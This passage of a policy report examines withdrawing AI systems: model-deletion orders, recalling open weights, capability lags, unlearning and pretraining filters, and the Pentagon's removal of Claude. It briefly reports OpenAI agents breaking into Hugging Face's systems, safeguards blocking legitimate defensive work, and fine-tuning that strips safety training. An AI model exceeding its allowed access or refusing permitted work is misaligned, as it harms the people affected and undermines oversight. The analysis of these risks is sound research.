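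The FTC extended the remedy in December 2023, when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores, and the FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A Lawfare discussion notes that the FTC alleged unfair use of the technology, whereas earlier cases had concerned unlawful data collection. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos, along with any models derived from them. Cybersecurity Law Report's *FTC's Rite Aid Order* describes the settlement as the first to extend the remedy to third parties. But Rite Aid only had to ask third parties that had received the data to delete their material. They were not defendants, so the order did not bind them in the same way.

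Derived models make it hard to say where a deletion order should end. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel warned that many models take other models' outputs as inputs, so deleting one tainted model may mean deleting several more. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argued that the remedy would often be disproportionate and contrary to law, citing the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. Destroying a general-purpose model over part of its training data would also take it away from millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Removing only the disputed information from the model would be less drastic, but it is a separate technical problem.

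### How the odds change with the number of holders

In each of these cases, the FTC knew which company to contact. Suppose instead that *n* holders each have a copy, and each independently deletes it with probability *p*. The chance that no copy remains is *p*ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a holder deletes its copy, is 0.99, the chance that five licensed hosts all delete theirs is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. With 1,000 holders it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and on average ten of them will still have the model. For 1,000 holders to have a 95% chance of all deleting their copies, each holder's chance of failing to do so must be only about 1 in 19,500.

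Assuming that holders act independently can be very misleading, because they answer to the same courts and copy one another's behaviour. If all 1,000 were law-abiding companies in one country, and the only doubt were whether a court would uphold the recall order, they would either all delete the model or all keep it. With a 99% chance of the order being upheld, the chance of a complete recall would also be 99%, even though each holder's own probability of deleting the model is the same as before.

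The formula also assumes that every holder is equally likely to delete the model. If 990 holders are certain to delete it and 10 never will, the average probability of deletion is again 0.99, but the chance of a complete recall is zero. Open-weight releases are probably closer to this case, since people who want a model for something harmful have the most reason to keep it.

The value of *n* can also change during the recall, because news of it may prompt people to download the model while they can. A single host may also have backups that different teams manage, and each backup needs to be deleted.

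### Stolen and published weights

The best chance of recalling every copy of stolen weights is soon after the theft. Suppose an employee copies a model onto a drive on Friday and the police seize the drive on Monday. If he made no other copies, they have recovered the only stolen one. But they may never find out whether he uploaded the file on Saturday. Once the file is circulating, the authorities can still prosecute him, but they may have no power over a stranger abroad who downloaded it. Copyright claims, the usual way to get files taken off websites, may also fail, because it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights.

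In an open-weight release, the developer deliberately gives the weights to strangers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer also provides the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run it. Anyone who downloads all this and has a suitable computer can run the model without further help from the developer.

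The developer can take the model off the site where it published it, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), determined people can still get copies if others have stored the model or posted it elsewhere. Repairing an open-weight model is also unreliable because the developer can only publish an update and hope that people install it, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. Developers who have built the flawed version into their products inherit its flaws.

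Tracing derived models is a little more promising. A developer can watermark a model's outputs or fingerprint the model so that people can trace adapted versions back to it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. It also suggests monitoring derived models on public sites. Monitoring could support a request to remove a particular model, but it would miss models on private servers.

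### How long a withdrawal keeps a capability back

Even a complete recall achieves little if another developer soon publishes a model that can do the same things. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

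In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in cyber capabilities between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months before it. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has fewer of them.

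Epoch AI has since published a separate figure for cyber. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October 2026, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months on average |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI, July 2026) | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI, July 2026) | Just under 7 months |
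| Cyber index (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI, September 2026) | About 7 months |

These figures give a rough upper limit on what withdrawing a model can achieve. If open-weight models trail by *L* months and a developer withdraws a model that is *a* months old, the withdrawal keeps the model's abilities from open-weight users for about *L* − *a* months. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 roughly matched it on the narrow cyber tasks in June. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.6 in May, people who relied on open-weight models would have gone without that level of skill for about a month. Anyone willing to pay for a closed model could have switched to GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about as good.

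The averages hide large differences between tasks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows why. Moonshot claims that the model beat Claude Fable 5, released the month before, at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on offensive cyber tasks, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, as The Decoder reported. Results also depend on how models are tested. The newsletter Interconnects points out that Epoch and CAISI both test models with simple, standard software rather than the coding tools that developers train them to use.

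A lag measures the age of the closed model that an open-weight model matches, not how far ahead the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scores 51 on another general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Fable 5 scores 60. AISI notes that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in cyber skill in April 2026, and that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. Withdrawing a model soon after such a jump might therefore hold its abilities back for longer than the average lag.

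### Learning from another model's outputs

Part of a model's ability can spread without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has its own weights but gains some of the strong model's skills, often at a much lower cost than developing them independently.

Distillation can produce uneven results. The Decoder suggested that it may explain Kimi K3's weakness at difficult cyber tasks. That would make sense if a distilled model learns mainly the kinds of work its developer could collect examples of, but nobody has shown that this happened with Kimi K3.

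Withdrawing the strong model stops anyone from collecting more of its answers, but people can still train on those they have saved. The models they train are also difficult to recall. Comparing files won't show that one model was trained on another's answers, because the weights are different. Similar answers don't prove it either, because both models may have learned from the same public text. Developers' terms of use often forbid this kind of training, but the terms may be hard to enforce, since the outputs, like the weights, may not be under copyright.

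### Whether release is wholly irreversible

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) states the usual view that "open release of model weights is irreversible." AISI agrees that a developer permanently loses the ability to withdraw a model or control who uses it. This seems right about the copies themselves, but the harm they can do may shrink for several reasons.

Old models lose much of their importance as better ones appear. Few people would now choose a chatbot from 2023, and an attack that worked then may fail against current defences. AISI regards the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. But some uses of a model don't go out of date. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. New fixes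 keep appearing, so the model could stay useful to attackers for years unless browser makers deliver fixes faster. And if a model could help somebody make a weapon, that help would be no less dangerous after a better model appeared.

Running the largest models also takes scarce hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 specialised 80-gigabyte chips. Few people own that many chips, but the weights fit on an ordinary external hard drive, so someone can keep a copy until the hardware gets cheaper, or pay a company that already has the chips. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude models. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch found in August 2025 that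 models small enough for consumer graphics cards match or exceed the best performance of a year earlier.

Many people run models on rented computers, so a government could limit a model's use by forbidding hosting companies to offer it. That would probably stop most casual use, but people could still run the model on private hardware or through hosts in other countries. Governments have been slow to try anything like this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risks has apparently not covered open models so far.

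In Bergen's terms, controls on hosts are containment, because they leave the source of the problem in place. They can make a release much less harmful, but somebody has to enforce them for as long as the model is dangerous.

### What users gain when nobody can recall a model

Many users want the same features that prevent a recall. Anthropic could cut off Fable 5's customers in June 2026, but nobody can do that to a company running an open-weight model on its own computers. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights, because users can depend on a model that the provider can't change or retire. They can also keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work.

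Open weights also help researchers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models make reliable scientific inference difficult and that extra information from the provider generally doesn't solve the problem. With open weights, another team can rerun an experiment on exactly the same model years later. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

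Independence from model developers helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to CBS News, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked some of the work, so it used open-weight models. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks were "real and distinct" but said that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

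Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who argues in the same article against open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. Hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work the same day and most hospitals don't.

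The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from what is already available. Recalling a model that is no more capable than existing open-weight ones would achieve little, so losing that option matters little by this standard. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next. A series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could all pass the test and still lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start.

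*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. A developer could first give the weights to a few hosts or research groups, and publish them later if nothing goes wrong. Users would have to wait for the independence that open weights offer, but until publication the developer would have only a few holders to contact if it needed to recall the model.

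## Withdrawing knowledge that has spread

A developer can't take back published weights, so before release it has to deal with any knowledge in the model that it doesn't want strangers to have. A court faces a related problem when it doesn't want to destroy a whole model over part of its training data. Both want to remove one thing and leave the rest. Similar difficulties arise with a published discovery, and with a public record that now contains a lot of AI-written text.

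### Removing information from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model. Policymakers have been interested in it since about 2016, largely because Europe's "right to be forgotten" lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. A company can delete a customer's row from a database because it knows where the row is. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company can't delete data from a model this way, because nobody can pick out the part of the weights that came from one training example.

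The surest way to remove data from a model is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Data that wasn't used in training can't have affected the weights, so anyone who trusts the company's records can check the removal by looking at the dataset. Researchers call retraining the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for large models, and thousands of people may ask for deletions. A company could save up the requests and retrain once. It could also plan for removal from the start, for example by training ten small models on separate tenths of the data and combining their answers. It would then have to retrain only one of them for each deletion request.

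Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model resembles one trained without the data. Some of these methods come with a mathematical proof, but the proofs rest on assumptions and usually give a probability instead of certainty. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and they don't carry over directly to models that write text. They are also hard to test, because the most direct test compares the adjusted model with a retrained one, and the company was trying to avoid paying for retraining.

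Even removing the data perfectly may not remove the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that if a film studio had every copyrighted picture of Spiderman deleted from a training set, the retrained model might still produce images of him, because these models generalise beyond their training examples. A court can order the removal of a particular file, but knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is a pattern spread over many files, and there is no agreed list of what to delete.

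Developers can instead suppress the knowledge by training the model to refuse certain requests or by blocking some of its answers, but the information stays in the weights. Suppressed knowledge has often proved recoverable, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes current unlearning techniques as fragile. Suppression is more useful on a developer's own servers, because people who run their own copy of a model can leave out any separate program that checks its answers.

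### Filtering before training

It may be easier to keep information out of a model than to remove it later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmless biology that stands in for knowledge relevant to weapons. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, a keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The strictest version dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and let nearly half of them back in. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

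The standard test of what the models knew has four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no visible effect on their general knowledge.

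The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted. They also still lacked this knowledge after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, while the same training undid one of the leading alternatives to filtering. Many companies adapt open-weight models to their own documents and could remove a safeguard this way without meaning to.

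Filtering does much less when a model can get the information another way, such as by reading the relevant passage in a prompt. Combining filtering with other safeguards helped, though no combination withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues also added false versions of the biology papers to the training data, expecting this to make the models more ignorant. The models' scores often went up instead, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject and the style of the questions.

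A filter that works on whole documents has to discard a long, useful article to remove one paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was only about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but 1.8 billion parameters is tiny compared with a model such as Kimi K3.

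Later work in 2026 gives reasons for caution. *DETER* (2026) compared filtering with a training process that also actively pushes a model away from medical text, and measured how much medical text would bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Models with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering and 2.09 million after active suppression. The second figure is about twenty times the first, but still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted far more text, but the two studies differ in subject, model size and what they measured (answering questions in one, predicting the words of an article in the other), so neither refutes the other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains the durability measured in *Deep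 Ignorance*.

These results suggest that filtering delays the spread of knowledge more than it withdraws it. A delay may be worth having if it requires so little, but every study here used small models and harmless subjects, so nobody has shown how long it would last in a leading model. Filtering also can't help with models that people have already downloaded. Developers may be reluctant to filter much. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that with enough computing, training on unfiltered web text can work best. It studied filtering for quality, but safety filters also remove data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

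### Withdrawing a discovery

In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the lawsuit drew attention to the article and appeared to confirm some of its guesses. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed government report on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, where a declassification mistake had put it.

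Changing a leaked password makes it useless, and a software company can fix a flaw that someone has described online, but knowledge of how to build a bomb stays usable because nobody can change the physics it relies on.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. If weapons designers retired without training successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it even if it had their documents.

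The history of the atomic bomb gives this some support. In 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing it. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American design from a spy in June 1945 and set out to copy it. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. US officials have said that Pakistan needed several years to master a proven design it got from China. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted in the 1980s but was short of skilled people and had no working design by 1991.

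Each of these cases has other explanations. Most of the countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, which takes years, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. The American designers who stressed the importance of their own judgement may have done so because they wanted to keep nuclear testing legal, although colleagues who favoured a test ban also thought this judgement was important. MacKenzie adds three reasons not to expect too much from forgetting. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which encourages people to keep trying. Related industries, such as nuclear power, preserve some of the relevant skills. A group that wanted only a crude weapon might be able to skip much of the work.

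Losing tacit knowledge would only slow a country trying to build nuclear weapons, perhaps long enough for inspectors to notice. Disarmament would also require control of nuclear material and governments that no longer wanted the weapons. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, with the loss of tacit knowledge as one part.

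### Whether AI could be uninvented

This argument applies to AI most strongly in the training of new leading models. Suppose all large training runs stopped for twenty years. The published papers would survive, but the engineers who could tell from a few odd measurements that a run was about to fail would have retired or moved on. Some of the old code would no longer run on newer computers. A new team would also need a huge number of specialised chips, which governments could monitor much as they monitor nuclear material. The team might take years to reach the point where its predecessors stopped, and a government might notice the attempt.

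The case against starts with the weights, which are a finished product. Anyone who has the file can copy and run it without understanding how it was trained, whereas someone with a bomb design still has to build the bomb. Code also automates many steps of the kind that nuclear engineers had to learn by hand. Where judgement is still necessary, a new team could recover it faster, since it could run a small training experiment in an afternoon, while a nuclear test takes a lot of preparation and is hard to hide. Mackenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American weapons designers at a few dozen at most. Far more people, in many countries, have trained language models. A surviving model could also help train the next one, as Anthropic's models already do.

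The short lag of open-weight models, four to seven months on most measures, is weaker evidence than it seems that other teams can quickly reinvent what the leaders keep to themselves. Those teams have been in constant practice, and some may have learned from the leaders' models, so we can infer little from their speed about a team starting after a twenty-year gap. However, much of what AI companies don't publish is probably secret but not tacit. For example, an engineer could write down the mix of data used to train a model, and a spy could steal the note.

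The argument therefore applies to the ability to train new leading models, at least for a while, but hardly at all to the use of existing ones. Anyone who wants to make AI harder to rebuild would have to rely mainly on controlling chips, though forgetting would help. A halt of a year or two would do little, because most of the people involved would still remember what they were doing.

### AI-written text in the public record

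Withdrawing AI-written text from the web would first require finding it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages saved between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

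The growth is uneven. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Government and university sites had less AI text than commercial ones. An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers. None of these figures measures how much of the text is wrong, and a page counts even if its author wrote it and used AI only to revise it.

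Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the raw share of flagged pages can mislead. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of them that a detector catches, and *f* the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share of all pages that it flags is then

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector correctly flags 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, so it would flag 5% of the web even if no page were written by AI. If it flags 23% of the web, the true share of AI pages is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 24%.

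Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary widely by language and type of site. One detector caught only 15% of the AI text in a test with several languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. Some error probably remains, because their corrected estimates for 2019, when few people had AI writing tools, still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central the sites are.

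This kind of correction works for the total but can't clean up the record page by page. In the example, 240 of 1,000 pages would contain AI text. The detector would catch 192 of them and wrongly flag 38 human-written pages. Deleting every flagged page would destroy those 38 and leave 48 pages with AI text, about 6% of the remainder.

Archives from before 2022 avoid this problem, and they become more valuable as AI text spreads because nobody can make more of them. Visokay and colleagues used them to estimate how often their detectors raised false alarms. Linguists can use them to study how people wrote before chatbots, and AI developers can use them to train models that don't pick up the style of earlier ones. But these archives are useful only if their dates are reliable, and anyone can write "2019" on a new page. Archivists can guard against false dates by publishing a digital fingerprint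 of each file when they save it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Old archives can't restore everything. They contain nothing about later events, and web archives miss most private letters and conversations, as well as pages their software never visited. Archives can show how people used to write, but they won't undo any habits people have since picked up from chatbots.

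### The lost baseline

NEDA could not have shown that people were as well served as before without records from its old helpline. Showing that skills or opinions have been restored also requires a record of what they were before. Suppose an office gives its staff an AI writing tool, withdraws it three years later and finds that they score 75 out of 100 on a writing test. The office can't tell from that score alone whether they have recovered, because they may have scored 85 or 65 before they had the tool.

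People's memories are a poor substitute for a record, because someone who has used a tool for years may not remember how well they managed without it. Comparing the staff with people who never used the tool may also mislead. Those people may have refused it because they were unusually good writers, and they have been reading AI-written text like everyone else.

When the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, weapons designers had no tests to check their computer programs against. Some came to trust the programs completely, according to people MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed. After testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. They could find the mistake because they could still test the weapons directly. But unaided writing and pre-AI opinion can be measured directly only before people start using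 AI.

A chatbot's effect on opinions is particularly hard to trace. A survey might find that most people in a town support a new road, after many of them have asked a chatbot about it. Without an earlier survey, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had changed anyone's mind. An earlier survey would show whether views had changed, but not why, since the news and neighbours also change people's minds. Surveying some people who hadn't asked a chatbot would help to separate these influences.

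| What to record | When | What it allows people to check later |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided results on a fixed set of tasks, with times and errors | Before people get the tool, then every year without it | Whether performance has returned to its earlier level |
| The tasks and the marking guide, kept private | At the first test | Whether old and new scores are comparable |
| Opinions, with reasons in people's own words | Before people consult AI on the subject | Whether views or reasons have changed |
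| Who uses AI, and for what | From the first day of use | Whether users have changed more than non-users |
| Dated copies of important texts, with digital fingerprints | When someone publishes them | Whether a text is older than the tool |

The tests also have to include enough people. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and an office tests 25 people before adoption and a different 25 after withdrawal. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(10²/25 + 10²/25), or about 2.8 points, so a real fall of 3 points would be hard to tell from chance. With 200 people each time, the standard error is 1 point, and the fall would be clear. Testing the same people twice usually requires fewer people.

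An organisation that introduces a tool gradually can get a comparison group at little extra cost by randomly choosing which offices start six months later. One that has already adopted AI everywhere can still start testing its staff now, which would show any further decline but not how much they had lost before the first test. Old exam papers and work samples may fill part of that gap if someone kept a record of the marks and the conditions under which people did the work.

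## Replacing an AI system that an organisation depends on

When an organisation switches off an AI system, someone or something else has to do the work. The organisation can replace the system with another company's model, or it can give the work back to people and ordinary software. Both options take much the same preparation, but an organisation that changes supplier still depends on AI as much as before.

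### The steps of a withdrawal

Suppose an insurer wants to stop using a model that sorts incoming claims, drafts letters and flags possible fraud. The insurer would have to take roughly these steps.

1. List everything that calls the model. The provider's bills and access logs will show calls that nobody remembered.
2. Rank the functions by how long each can lapse before it does serious harm.
3. Choose a substitute for each function, which may be another model, an older program with fixed rules, or people.
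4. Move the data. This covers the claim records, and also the prompts, the examples and the corrections that staff have built up.
5. Get the new arrangement approved by security reviewers and, in some industries, a regulator.
6. Retrain the users.
7. Run the old and new arrangements in parallel on the same claims and compare the results.
8. Cut over, which means moving live work to the substitute and then ending the old model's access.

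The second step shows where the insurer needs a stopgap. The figures here are invented.

| Function | Longest tolerable lapse | Substitute | Time until it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting urgent claims | 4 hours | Staff with a checklist | 1 hour |
| Letters to customers | 1 week | Standard templates | 2 days |
| Fraud checks | 1 month | Another model | 5 months |
| Monthly report | 3 months | A spreadsheet | 2 weeks |

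Only the fraud checks would lapse for too long. Until the new model is ready, the insurer could have staff read every tenth claim or use the old model for fraud checks alone.

If the two models disagree on 60 of 1,000 claims while running in parallel, staff can check those 60 to see which model was right more often. They will still miss any claim that both models got wrong in the same way, so they should also check a random sample of the other 940.

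### The order to remove Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude models from most or all of its work. Anthropic had announced a contract with the department, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. By February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It ran there through a partnership with the data company Palantir. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used it more like a chatbot than an agent. It summarised large amounts of information but could not launch a weapon.

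Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked the company on social media, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Trump said the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Hegseth called it a "supply chain risk", a label that officials normally use only for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and set a six-month deadline for phasing out Claude. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*.

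Reports date the designation anywhere from 27 February to 5 March because it happened in stages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, separates Hegseth's formal decision from the notice to Anthropic. O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026) dates the department's public statement to a day after the notice. The deadline also moved when a second memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the 180-day period.

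| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation on social media | 27 August |
| 3 March | He makes the formal determination | |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice | |
| 5 March | The department announces it publicly | |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gives units 180 days | 2 September |
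| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical memo | 29 September |

The second memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. A judge had issued a preliminary injunction against the designation a week earlier, which may explain the change.

The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors' work for the department, according to CBS News. Only Davies could grant exemptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that she would consider them only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". A unit seeking one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The exemptions follow the same logic as ranking functions by how long they can lapse, since they allow more time where a gap would be dangerous.

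### Three months or eighteen

Estimates of the time needed ranged from minutes to months, largely because people were timing different steps. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cited sources who expected the military to need three months or longer to have such a powerful tool on its classified networks again.

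The longest estimates were for recertification. One contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that it could take months to recertify systems that ran on Anthropic's products. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that it would take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) applied the 18-month figure to replacing Claude as a whole, but Saunders was estimating certification time.

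Some of the work was in software that people had built around the model. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to organise intelligence and choose targets, contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven as well as replace the model. Other developers expected to lose agents they had made to sift data. Some staff had already stopped using Claude for searches and gone back to doing them by hand in Microsoft Excel.

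Users also had to unlearn habits. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and could, at first, miss the different ones the new model made. The heaviest users had the most to relearn, because they knew Claude's weaknesses best and had built the most around Claude.

Many of the people told to replace Claude did not want to. One contractor said that IT staff had only recently got military users comfortable with AI and thought the order was stupid. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

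### What replaced Claude

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement in February, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

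However, several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline). Several also described Claude as part of Maven. Michael had an interest in presenting the move as smooth, while some of the BBC's sources were former officials or contractors who may not have known about every change. If the department's statement was accurate, the withdrawal took a little over seven months from the first announcement. Saunders expected certification alone to take much longer, although the department may have shortened its usual reviews.

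It is also unclear how good the substitutes are. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but xAI may have improved it since. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Much of the lost time may therefore have come from those limits, and using Claude on the same platform would not have recovered it.

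### What the courts decided

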